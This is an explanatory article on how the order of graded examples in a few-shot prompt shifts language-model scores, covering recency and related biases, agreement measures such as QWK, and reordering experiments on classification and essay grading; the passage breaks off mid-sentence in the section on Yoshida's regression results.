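# How the Order of Graded Examples in a Prompt Shifts a Language Model's Scores

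## How a language model grades from examples, and what an order effect is

Teachers, examination researchers and AI developers use large language models to score texts such as student essays, exam answers and the replies of other AI systems. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, and researchers call one that scores or compares texts an LLM judge. People often show a judge what standard to apply by giving it a few texts with their grades. Experiments since 2021 have found that the order of these graded examples often changes the score of a new text, although it should not, and that the last example often has the most influence.

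### A scoring prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked or graded examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. The invented few-shot prompt below has the usual parts, but its essays are much shorter than real ones.

```
Rate the last essay from 1 to 5, using the rubric.
Three essays with expert ratings serve as a guide.

RUBRIC
5  Clear position, developed reasons, hardly any errors
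4  Clear position, good reasons, few errors
3  Position and some reasons, noticeable errors
2  Weak reasons, frequent errors
1  Hardly understandable

ESSAY: Car is bad for city. It make noise and people not like.
SCORE: 2

ESSAY: Cities should limit cars because they cause pollution.
Also there is less space for the people.
SCORE: 3

ESSAY: Closing the centre to cars would cut noise and free space
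for walking, though shops would still need deliveries.
SCORE: 4

ESSAY: I think cars should stay because many people live far from
work, but better buses can change this.
SCORE:
```

The three examples are graded low, medium and high, in that order, so the order is written LMH, and the reverse is HML. This notation and the coding of the grades as 2, 3 and 4 come from *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024). The essays in that study were written by learners of English, and experts had rated them only as low, medium or high, while the rubric had 5 points. In a trial on 200 essays, coding the grades as 2, 3 and 4 gave better agreement with the human raters than 1, 3 and 5 or 1.5, 3 and 4.5.

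Prompts differ in layout, which may influence the effect of example order. Yoshida's template puts the new essay near the top, before the rubric and the examples, so the last example is almost next to the place for the score. In the prompt above, the new essay comes between the last example and the place for the score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide a scoring prompt into a task description, the text to evaluate, optional reference answers with scores, and a rubric. They then change one part, keep the text to evaluate the same, and check whether its score changes. An order experiment does the same by changing the order of the examples.

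### From the prompt to a score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. At the empty place after the last "SCORE:" it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could print next. If $z_k$ is the logit of the token for score $k$, the probability of that score among the five allowed ones is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}+e^{z_5}}.$$

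The examples affect the score only by changing these logits. The model's parameters, the numbers that its training fixed, stay as they were. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning. Suppose that the prompt above, in two orders, led to these (invented) probabilities for the new essay:

| Order | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
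| LMH | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.23 |
| HML | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 3 | 2.83 |

The mean score, which weights each possible score by its probability, differs by 0.4 points between the two orders. The printed score is 3 both times, so it doesn't show this effect. The printed score can also exaggerate an effect. If 3 and 4 are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can move it by a whole point.

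The probabilities a model assigns to the possible scores provide useful information beyond the printed score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared using the mean of these probabilities' distribution with using the most likely score, on pairs of answers where humans had marked the better one. The mean picked the better answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also found that the probabilities become more concentrated when a judge writes out its reasoning before the score. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, the average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

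Some judges put nearly all the probability on one score. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade answers about images and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of the probability on one score in 83% of cases. With such a judge, an order effect would probably appear as a full-point jump on a few texts and no change on the rest. Some providers also don't release the probabilities, so researchers see only the printed scores.

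### Why the order should not matter

Each example pairs a text with a grade, and its position in the prompt doesn't affect whether that grade is correct. A prompt could give the order meaning, for instance by calling the last example the most reliable, but scoring prompts normally don't. An ideal grader would therefore give the new essay the same score whatever the order of the examples. An order effect is any change in the output when the same examples appear in a different order.

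There are $k! = k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$ ways to order $k$ examples. Three essays have six orders (LMH, LHM, MLH, MHL, HLM and HML), four have 24 and eight have 40,320, so trying every order is impractical beyond a handful of examples. Yoshida's experiment had 27 kinds of three-example prompt because it also allowed repeated grades, such as HHH. Only six of the 27 contain each grade once, and comparing HHL with LMH, for example, changes the mix of grades as well as their order.

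Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, describe a prompt as a format, a set of examples and a permutation, which is the order of those examples. They explain that the order can matter because a language model updates its internal state from left to right as it processes the text.

Random variation can look like an order effect. Many systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt may produce a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Both Yoshida and Li et al. set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model outputs the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a difference between two orders is weak evidence of an order effect unless it exceeds the difference between repeated runs of the same order.

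### Names for the biases

Researchers use several overlapping names for the ways graded examples shift a score. The cases in this table all involve a new essay that deserves a 3.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recency effect | The examples nearest the end have the most influence | The essay gets 3.2 after LMH and 2.8 after HML |
| Primacy effect | The earliest examples have the most influence | The essay gets 2.8 after LMH and 3.2 after HML |
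| Majority label bias | The model tends to give the most frequent grade among the examples, whatever their order | The essay gets a 2 after LLH, LHL and HLL alike |
| Anchoring | A number seen earlier pulls a later numerical judgement | A stray "5" in the prompt lifts the score to 3.4 |
| Assimilation | The score moves towards the grades seen before it | After a high essay it gets 3.4 |
| Contrast | The score moves away from the grades seen before it | After the same high essay it gets 2.6 |

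Zhao and colleagues introduced majority label bias and recency bias to the study of prompts, in experiments where OpenAI's GPT-3 sorted texts into categories. Yoshida adapted both definitions to essay grades. Primacy and recency are older terms from memory research, where people recall the first and last items of a list best. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* notes a parallel in competitions, where contestants who perform first or last receive better evaluations. The effect in a few-shot prompt differs from this because a new text's score is affected by the positions of other texts rather than by its own.

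The idea of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

Researchers have studied assimilation and contrast for longer in human examiners than in language models. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* defines a sequential effect as the influence of a rater's previous ratings on the score of the current essay. After weak essays, a rater can score the current one higher than they otherwise would (contrast) or lower (assimilation). The analogy with a language model is loose, because someone else gave the earlier grades in a few-shot prompt.

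A comparison of LMH with HML cannot by itself tell all these effects apart, and a little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the example grades, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the first, second and third positions. LMH then adds $2w_1+3w_2+4w_3$ and HML adds $4w_1+3w_2+2w_3$. The difference is

$$\text{score}_{LMH}-\text{score}_{HML}=2(w_3-w_1).$$

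The 0.4-point difference in the earlier table would mean that the last weight exceeds the first by 0.2. This could happen because the last essay pulls the score toward its own grade, or because the first essay pushes the score away from its grade. Trying all six orders also tests the middle position, but it can't show which explanation is right. The three grades add up to 9 in every order, so adding the same amount to all three weights raises every score equally and leaves the differences unchanged. Real models may not follow such a simple sum, but reordering alone measures only how the positions compare with each other.

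To find out whether examples pull a model's scores toward their own grades or push them away, an experimenter has to change the examples' grades, add an example or remove one. Li and colleagues came to the subject while using a language model to score a financial advice assistant. When they added a single example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

### Shift, ranking and agreement

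An order effect can raise or lower the scores as a whole, change which texts come out ahead of which, or change how well the scores match those of human graders. These are separate outcomes, and one can occur without the others. Here a different order adds exactly half a point to each of five scores, and the pass mark is 3:

| Text | Score in one order | Score in another order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
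| A | 2.3 | 2.8 | Fails both times |
| B | 2.7 | 3.2 | Fails, then passes |
| C | 2.9 | 3.4 | Fails, then passes |
| D | 3.2 | 3.7 | Passes both times |
| E | 3.8 | 4.3 | Passes both times |

The ranking is identical, so anyone who wanted only the best text would notice no difference, but the number of passes has doubled from two to four.

A grader's severity is its overall tendency to score low or high, and models differ widely in it even when the order of examples is left unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve LLM judges on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving examination marked from 0 to 1000, and found a gap of 219 points between the most severe and the most lenient. The usual statistic for severity is signed bias, the average of model score minus human score, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in it. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5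 Flash scored poor answers too high and good answers too low, so its signed bias was only −0.05 on a five-point scale, although its average error, ignoring the sign, was 1.12 points.

In the same study, the judge that was best at ranking answers was the least accurate at scoring them. Of the three judges, Gemini had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.46) but also the largest average error, while Phi-4 had the lowest correlation (0.30) and the smallest average error (1.01).

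For agreement with human graders, essay researchers mostly use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}.$$

$O_{ab}$ is the number of texts to which the human gave grade $a$ and the model grade $b$. $E_{ab}$ is the number to expect if the two had nothing to do with each other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take ten essays:

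| Human grade | Model gives 2 | Model gives 3 | Model gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Four essays are off by one grade, so the numerator is 4. In the denominator, each cell's expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by ten. The cell for a human grade of 2 and a model grade of 4 has an expected count of 0.9, and a two-grade gap has weight 4, so the cell contributes 3.6. The contributions from all the cells add up to 12, so QWK is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67.

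Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, point out that the top sum is simply the squared error between the two sets of grades, up to a constant factor. A form that de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, set out is more useful for order effects:

$$\text{QWK}=\frac{2s_{12}}{s_1^2+s_2^2+\frac{n}{n-1}(m_1-m_2)^2}.$$

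Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two graders' mean scores, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ their variances, $s_{12}$ the covariance and $n$ the number of texts. A uniform shift changes only the gap between the means. If the means start out equal, as in the ten-essay table, any shift lowers QWK but doesn't change the correlation. If the model was scoring too low, an order that raises its scores improves QWK. Yoshida's essay results include both increases and decreases in QWK. So a higher QWK after reordering doesn't mean the order effect is small.

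QWK also compares the model with humans, when the direct question is whether two prompts give the same score. Flip rate and mean absolute deviation (MAD) answer that. With $s_i$ as the score of text $i$ in one order and $s_i'$ as its score in another, Li and colleagues' definitions become

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{number of texts with } s_i'\neq s_i}{n},\qquad \text{MAD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i'-s_i|.$$

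MAD resembles the mean absolute error that *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports, but that error measures the distance from a human mark. Dividing MAD by the flip rate gives the average size of the change among texts whose scores changed. When Li and colleagues listed the rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its score on 23.6% of one set of answers, with a MAD of 0.29, so the scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average.

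The next table shows three changes applied to the ten essays. In the third change, the model's scores for the four essays that the human graded 3 go from 2, 3, 3 and 4 to 3, 4, 2 and 3.

| Change between two orders | Mean shift | Correlation between the two sets of model scores | QWK with the human, after the change | Flip rate | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by half a point | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.5 |
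| Every score rises by one point | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 100% | 1.0 |
| The four middle essays exchange scores | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the average score and QWK are unchanged, although four out of ten writers have a different grade. Flip rates also depend on the scale. Almost any disturbance flips a score on a 100-point scale, but even a sizeable one may flip none on a three-point scale, so flip rates are hard to compare between studies unless they used the same scale.

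## Reordering experiments on labelled examples in classification tasks

The first experiments on example order used classification tasks, in which a model sorts a text into one of a few categories and the examples have category labels instead of grades. Every answer is right or wrong, so an order effect can appear directly as a change in accuracy. The models in those experiments are long out of date, and the effect is usually smaller in newer models, but researchers still use much the same designs.

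### GPT-3 and the last label

Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that are either positive or negative. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences, followed by a new one to label. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran all 24 orders of each set. Half the test sentences are positive, so a model that gives the same answer every time would score about 50%. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With just two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed.

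To find the cause, they varied the mix and order of labels in the prompt and counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a balanced set of new sentences, where half the answers should be "Positive". With two positive (P) and two negative (N) examples, neither label has a majority, so majority label bias cannot explain differences between orders. After PPNN, the model strongly favoured "Negative". In PPPN, the majority favours "Positive" but the last example favours "Negative". Nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative", so the last example outweighed the three before it.

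The same bias appeared when the model had to complete factual sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, GPT-3 repeated the first example's answer in 20.7% of cases, the second's in 19.8%, the third's in 29.9% and the fourth's in 26.8%. Some repeats are correct, since a new question can share its answer with an example. After subtracting the rate at which that happened, Zhao and colleagues found an excess of 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points. The excess was largest for the fourth example, although the third had the highest raw rate.

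At least one later paper reports this result backwards. In its review of earlier work, *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes GPT-3's order sensitivity to over-reliance on early examples. The original paper attributes it to answers near the end of the prompt, and both of its experiments on the point support that.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities in one direction, which matters for grading. With one SST-2 prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability for many negative reviews, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many errors. A 68% cut-off would have given 94% accuracy, so the model was still ranking the reviews well. The researchers based a correction method on this observation.

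### Whether a good order suits every model

If the last label always had the same effect, a good order for one model should be good for others. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. On each model, they ran all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples with balanced labels. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others around 50%.

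Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders for the small and the large GPT-3 had a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

They then ignored which sentence stood where and compared only the six possible label patterns, from NNPP to PPNN. The models' rankings of these patterns didn't agree either. This is weaker evidence against a general recency effect than it seems, because accuracy also depends on which label a model already favours. Suppose that one model leans towards "Negative" and another towards "Positive", and that a positive example at the end pulls both towards "Positive". The first model would become more accurate and the second less, so their rankings would disagree even though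 recency works the same way in both. A test for recency has to count how often a model gives each label, as in the GPT-3 experiment, and not only how often it is right.

Lu and colleagues looked at the predicted labels of the failing prompts and found that most of those prompts led the model to give one label far too often. So bad orders seem to lower accuracy mainly by biasing the model toward one label. The direction and strength of this bias differ between models.

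### The influence of a single position

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured each position separately. They define the influence of an example $x$ as the average accuracy of prompts that contain it minus the average accuracy of prompts that don't:

$$I(x)=\overline{\text{acc}}(\text{prompts with }x)-\overline{\text{acc}}(\text{prompts without }x).$$

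The order experiment used 100 examples from CB, a task about whether a short text supports a statement, divided into four groups to build four-example prompts. It tested all 24 orders on OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and estimated each example's influence at each position. The absolute influence, which ignores whether an example helps or harms, was about 2 percentage points larger at the last position than at the first. The estimates also varied more at each later position.

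This effect is modest compared with the GPT-3 results, but the measure is different, because an influence is averaged over many prompts and concerns only accuracy. A last example that pulls answers towards its own label will help on some test items and harm on others, and these changes partly cancel out. The result shows that the choice of the last example matters more than the choice of the first, but not in which direction the last example moved the answers.

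Position effects are much larger when the experimenter sets one example against the rest. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with example labels so misleading that accuracy was 0%. Placing one corrective example last, after seven misleading ones, raised accuracy to 100%. The same example in first place had no effect. Because the prompts were built to mislead, the result shows how strong recency can become but gives little indication of its usual size.

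Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILE*, found a similar pattern in a more natural setting. Their benchmark consists of questions about medical images, each with a few example questions that medical experts chose for it. To study order, they tested nine models that accept images on the 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the new question, and they controlled where that example stood. Accuracy was up to 47 points lower when the matching example came first than when it came later, and up to 71 points higher when it came last than when it came earlier.

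Those figures are the largest among the nine models, and with 69 problems, each problem counts for about 1.4 points. All nine models' scores changed in the same direction when the matching example moved to the front. The gain could occur without any better understanding of the images. A model that ignored the image and copied the last example's answer would score 100% with the matching example at the end and 0% with a different answer there. On real questions, nobody knows in advance which example has the right answer, so favouring the last one would often lead to wrong answers.

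### Moving all the examples together

In a related experiment, Cobbina and Zhou (2025, *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*) kept the examples in the same order but moved them as a block. They tested ten open models of up to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, with five examples each. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds general instructions, and then the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or at the end of that message, after the question.

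Placing the examples early gave the best accuracy on average. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions, examples at the very start of the prompt raised accuracy by 18% over a prompt with no examples. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model sorted news items by topic, moving the examples from their usual place at the start of the user's message changed up to 45.5% of its answers.

There were exceptions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Moving the block of examples from the first position to the last cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% in the 70-billion version.

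Cobbina and Zhou call the general advantage of early placement a primacy bias. This differs from a primacy effect among examples, because they never swapped the first example with the last. The result is therefore compatible with recency inside the block and with the experiments above. It is relevant to essay scoring because Yoshida's template puts the new essay before the graded examples, which resembles the placement that did worst on average in Cobbina and Zhou's tests.

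### Larger and newer models

Larger models' scores often vary less with example order, but size alone doesn't remove the effect. The next table gives average accuracies from Lu and colleagues in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. The runs varied both the examples and their order, so the deviations partly reflect the choice of examples. SST-5 contains film reviews with five labels from "terrible" to "great", and Subj contains sentences labelled subjective or objective.

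| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | SST-5 | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 58.9 (7.8) | 29.0 (4.9) | 52.1 (0.7) |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | 61.0 (13.2) | 25.9 (5.9) | 54.4 (7.9) |
| GPT-2 | 0.8 billion | 74.5 (10.3) | 34.7 (8.2) | 56.4 (9.1) |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 66.8 (10.8) | 41.7 (6.7) | 59.7 (10.4) |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 78.0 (10.7) | 35.3 (6.9) | 49.1 (2.9) |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 93.9 (0.6) | 54.4 (2.5) | 71.2 (7.3) |

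On SST-2 the variation almost vanishes in the largest model, while on Subj it is still 7.3 points. A small deviation can also result from guessing, as with the smallest GPT-2 on Subj, where accuracy is so close to chance that reordering can hardly lower it. The figures for the largest model rest on less evidence, since cost limited that test to two sets of examples with 12 orders each.

Li, Wang and colleagues separated order from the choice of examples. They drew ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test items every time. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, and sd is the standard deviation, their two measures are

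$$\text{order}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{sd}_j(a_{ij}),\qquad \text{selection}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\operatorname{sd}_i(a_{ij}).$$

One study tested open models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, with 8 to 28 examples in the prompt. Scores varied by an average of 2.0 percentage points when the order of the examples changed and 2.3 when the examples themselves changed. The closeness of these figures is the paper's main result, because many researchers had focused on choosing the right examples and treated their order as secondary. The choice of examples affected scores about 9% more than their order did in classification tasks, and 46% more in tasks with free answers, mostly mathematics.

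The average standard deviation of 2 points can't be compared directly with the GPT-3 range of 54.3% to 93.4%. With ten orders, the best and worst scores typically lie about three standard deviations apart, so 2 points correspond to a gap of around 6. That is still far less than in 2021, though the tasks differ and the newer prompts contain more examples.

Some effects were much larger than the average. When the examples were reordered, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, but only about 1 point on news topics. In a second experiment with 128 orders, the same model averaged 32.6% accuracy on DBPedia and reached 64.3% with the best order. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved only from an average of 77.4% to 80.0% with its best order.

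In the Qwen2.5 family, the deviation due to example order fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. The trend is unreliable across families. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a deviation of 1.6 points, and GPT-5 nano had one of 2.3. GPT-5 nano was also one of only two models for which the order of examples mattered more than the choice of examples. An order that worked well on one task was again of little use on others. The best orders for GSM8K gave 14.5% on a harder mathematics test, where an average order gave 14.8%.

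Cobbina and Zhou found that moving the whole block of examples also had less effect on larger models. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under 10% in the 70-billion version. On summaries and arithmetic, the large models still changed most of their answers.

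*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) covers text classification and linear regression with a method that accounts for which examples a prompt contains but not their order. To check whether order mattered, the researchers reordered the same examples several times. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of the model's error, was about 11% of its average, and they concluded that order could be left out. They expect larger effects in mathematical reasoning. Their check measured average error over a task, which can stay steady while individual answers change.

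In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of small open models such as Qwen3-4B, reordering twelve examples left the average margin unchanged but moved the margin on half of the individual prompts by more than one nat, a unit of log-probability. When two answers compete, a change of one nat multiplies or divides the odds between them by about 2.7, which would turn a probability of 60% into 80% or 36%. A developer who compares average accuracy would see no order effect here, although many individual answers had become much more or less certain.

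### From a few examples to a thousand

Within the range that early models could handle, adding examples reduced the influence of the last one only slightly or not at all. Zhao and colleagues still found high variation with 16 examples, though they varied the examples as well as the order. Lu and colleagues added examples to GPT-2 prompts, tried up to 24 orders each time, and found that the variation stayed high and sometimes grew. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports the same for two to seven examples in a task where models of different sizes choose software tools for a request.

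Newer models accept much longer prompts, in which the order of examples can matter less. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) gave models of about 7 billion parameters up to two thousand examples on five classification tasks. They shuffled the examples three times and counted how many answers changed. On every task, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten.

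But a random shuffle is a mild test when there are many examples, because nearly every shuffle of a thousand mixes the labels well throughout. Bertsch and colleagues also tried grouping the examples by label. This made little difference with few examples, but with 1,169 examples on a task with 151 kinds of customer request, it cut a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reports a similar decline in most of the models it covers. Some, such as Mistral and InternLM2, could handle only the labels near the end of a grouped prompt, while ChatGLM3-6B-32K lost just 3.3%. Using more examples therefore reduces the effect of random ordering more than the effect of systematic ordering.

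In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared classification with two reasoning tasks, mathematics and questions about detective stories, in which each example includes the reasoning that leads to the answer. They tested Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B with the same examples in five random orders, using up to 128 examples. Accuracy varied little between orders on classification, but on the reasoning tasks the variation grew as they added examples.

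They also compared two deliberate orders of the same examples. In one, the content changed gradually from one example to the next. In the other, it changed direction abruptly, although neighbouring examples were still related. The table shows the gradual order's advantage in percentage points, calculated from their accuracies.

| Model | Task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
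| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.2 is the most capable model in any of these experiments, and with 16 geometry examples its accuracy was 80.4% in the gradual order and 72.7% in the other. The gradual order did better in all sixteen comparisons. However, the gap doesn't grow steadily with the number of examples, and in two of the four rows it nearly disappears. This pattern fits poorly with the growing variation across random orders. Some of the smaller gaps may also be random variation between runs. The comparison concerns the sequence of topics and methods, so it provides no evidence for or against recency.

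The results with few examples are probably more relevant to grading. A prompt with three graded essays is well within the range where adding examples did little to make results more stable. Examples that also explain each grade somewhat resemble worked solutions, but none of these studies tested such examples.

### From class labels to grades

Class labels have no order, and this limits what the experiments can tell us about scores. Suppose that a new essay deserves a 2 and that the last example has a 4. The last example could raise the score in two ways. It could make the model more likely to copy the 4, or it could make the model more lenient, so that some essays worth a 2 get a 3. These invented probabilities show both:

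| Case | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Copying the last grade | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.225 | 0.145 | 0 | 2.425 |
| More lenient scoring | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.425 |

Copying and leniency raise the mean equally, but copying mainly creates a few large errors, while leniency creates many small ones. The two mechanisms give the same result when the only labels are "Positive" and "Negative", so we can't tell from the GPT-3 experiments which one to expect in an essay grader.

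Contrast causes a similar difficulty. A grader that moves away from a high example gives a lower score, but a model that moves away from the label "sports" could choose "business" or "technology", and neither is the opposite of sports. Experiments with several unordered classes can show that a model avoids the last label, but not that it shifts along a scale.

SST-5, which has five labels from "terrible" to "great", is the closest of these tasks to grading, and order affected accuracy there too. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 averaged 41.7% accuracy across orders and 50.9% with the four best orders, which were chosen using the right answers. For the largest GPT-3, the figures were 54.4% and 58.2%. But Lu and colleagues counted only exact matches, so calling a great film "good" counted as much of an error as calling it "terrible". We therefore can't tell from their figures whether a bad order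 made the model harsher, more generous or just erratic.

The shift in probabilities that Zhao and colleagues found corresponds to a change in severity in grading. Essays may be more affected by this shift than film reviews, because most reviews are plainly positive or negative, whereas many essays lie near the border between two grades.

A teacher may well sort the examples from worst to best, as in the LMH prompt. Three essays provide too little grouping to cause the losses that Bertsch and colleagues found in very long prompts. But sorting always puts an extreme grade last, in the position that had the most influence on GPT-3's answers.

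## Reordering experiments on graded essays

Yoshida ran the most complete experiment on whether the last graded essay in a prompt makes a model score more harshly or more generously. It covers every sequence of high (H), medium (M) and low (L) grades with up to three examples. Some sequences, such as HHL and HHH, differ in only one grade, so researchers can distinguish a shift towards the last essay's grade from a shift away from the first one's.

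### Yoshida's essays, models and prompts

The essays come from TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 answers to eight exam questions. Yoshida drew 72 essays, nine for each question, with three from each level the experts had assigned. Six OpenAI models graded them: the June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One example allows 3 grade sequences, two allow 9 and three allow 27, for a total of 39. For each sequence, Yoshida randomly drew three sets of example essays, none of them from the 72 essays to be scored. These 117 prompts and one zero-shot prompt make 118. The abstract gives 119, but 118 matches the 50,976 ratings that Yoshida reports (72 essays × 118 prompts × 6 models).

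Yoshida calculated QWK after grouping the models' scores into high (4 or 5), medium (3) and low (1 or 2). GPT-4 from June 2023 agreed best with the experts on average, and its QWK varied least from prompt to prompt. Two of the GPT-3.5 versions did better with most sets of examples than with none, while GPT-4 from January 2024 did best without examples.

### How far the last essay moved the scores

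Yoshida measured the influence of the examples with a regression, which estimates how much each feature of the prompt adds to the score when the other features stay the same. It uses only the three-example prompts, 81 for each model:

$$\frac{\text{score}}{5}=\alpha+\beta_{Hn}H_n+\beta_{Mn}M_n+\beta_{Ln}L_n+\beta_{Hl}H_l+\beta_{Ml}M_l+\beta_{Ll}L_l.$$

$H_n$, $M_n$ and $L_n$ are the numbers of high, medium and low examples. $H_l$ is 1 if the last example is high and 0 if it isn't, and $M_l$ and $L_l* work the same way for medium and low. For LMH, all three counts are 1, $H_l$ is 1, and $M_l$ and $L_l$ are 0. Yoshida rescaled the six variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, fitted the equation separately for each essay, and averaged the coefficients over the 72 essays. An asterisk marks coefficients that differ from zero at the 5% level after correction for multiple testing.

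| Model | High count | Medium count | Low count | High last | Medium last | Low last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −0.0024 | 0.0060\* | −0.0036\* | 0.0123\* | 0.0013 | −0.0136\* |
| GPT-3.5, Nov. 2023 | −0.0005 | 0.0021 | −0.0017 | 0.0136\* | 0.0037 | −0.0173\* |
| GPT-3.5, Jan. 2024 | −0.0049 | −0.0007 | 0.0057\* | 0.0150\* | 0.0057\* | −0.0207\* |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.0014 | −0.0013 | −0.0001 | 0.0020\* | 0.0015 | −0.0035\* |
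| GPT-4, Nov. 2023 | 0.0023 | −0.0024 | 0.0001 | −0.0013 | 0.0023\* | −0.0010 |
| GPT-4, Jan. 2024 | −0.0004 | −0.0005 | 0.0009 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Only the differences between the three "last" coefficients are meaningful. Every prompt ends with exactly one essay, so $H_l+M_l+L_l$ is always 1, and after rescaling the three variables always add up to 0. Adding 0.01 to all three coefficients would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the data can't determine their level. In each row of the table, these coefficients sum to zero, so each one compares an ending with the average of the three possible endings. The 0.0150 for a high last essay doesn't show that such an essay raises scores above what the model would give without it. Likewise, only the differences between the count coefficients are meaningful, because the counts always add up to 3.

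Yoshida doesn't express these effects in points, but the published coefficients are enough to calculate them. An indicator that equals 1 in a third of the prompts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}\approx 0.471$. Changing the last essay from low to high, while the mix of grades stays the same, therefore changes the score by

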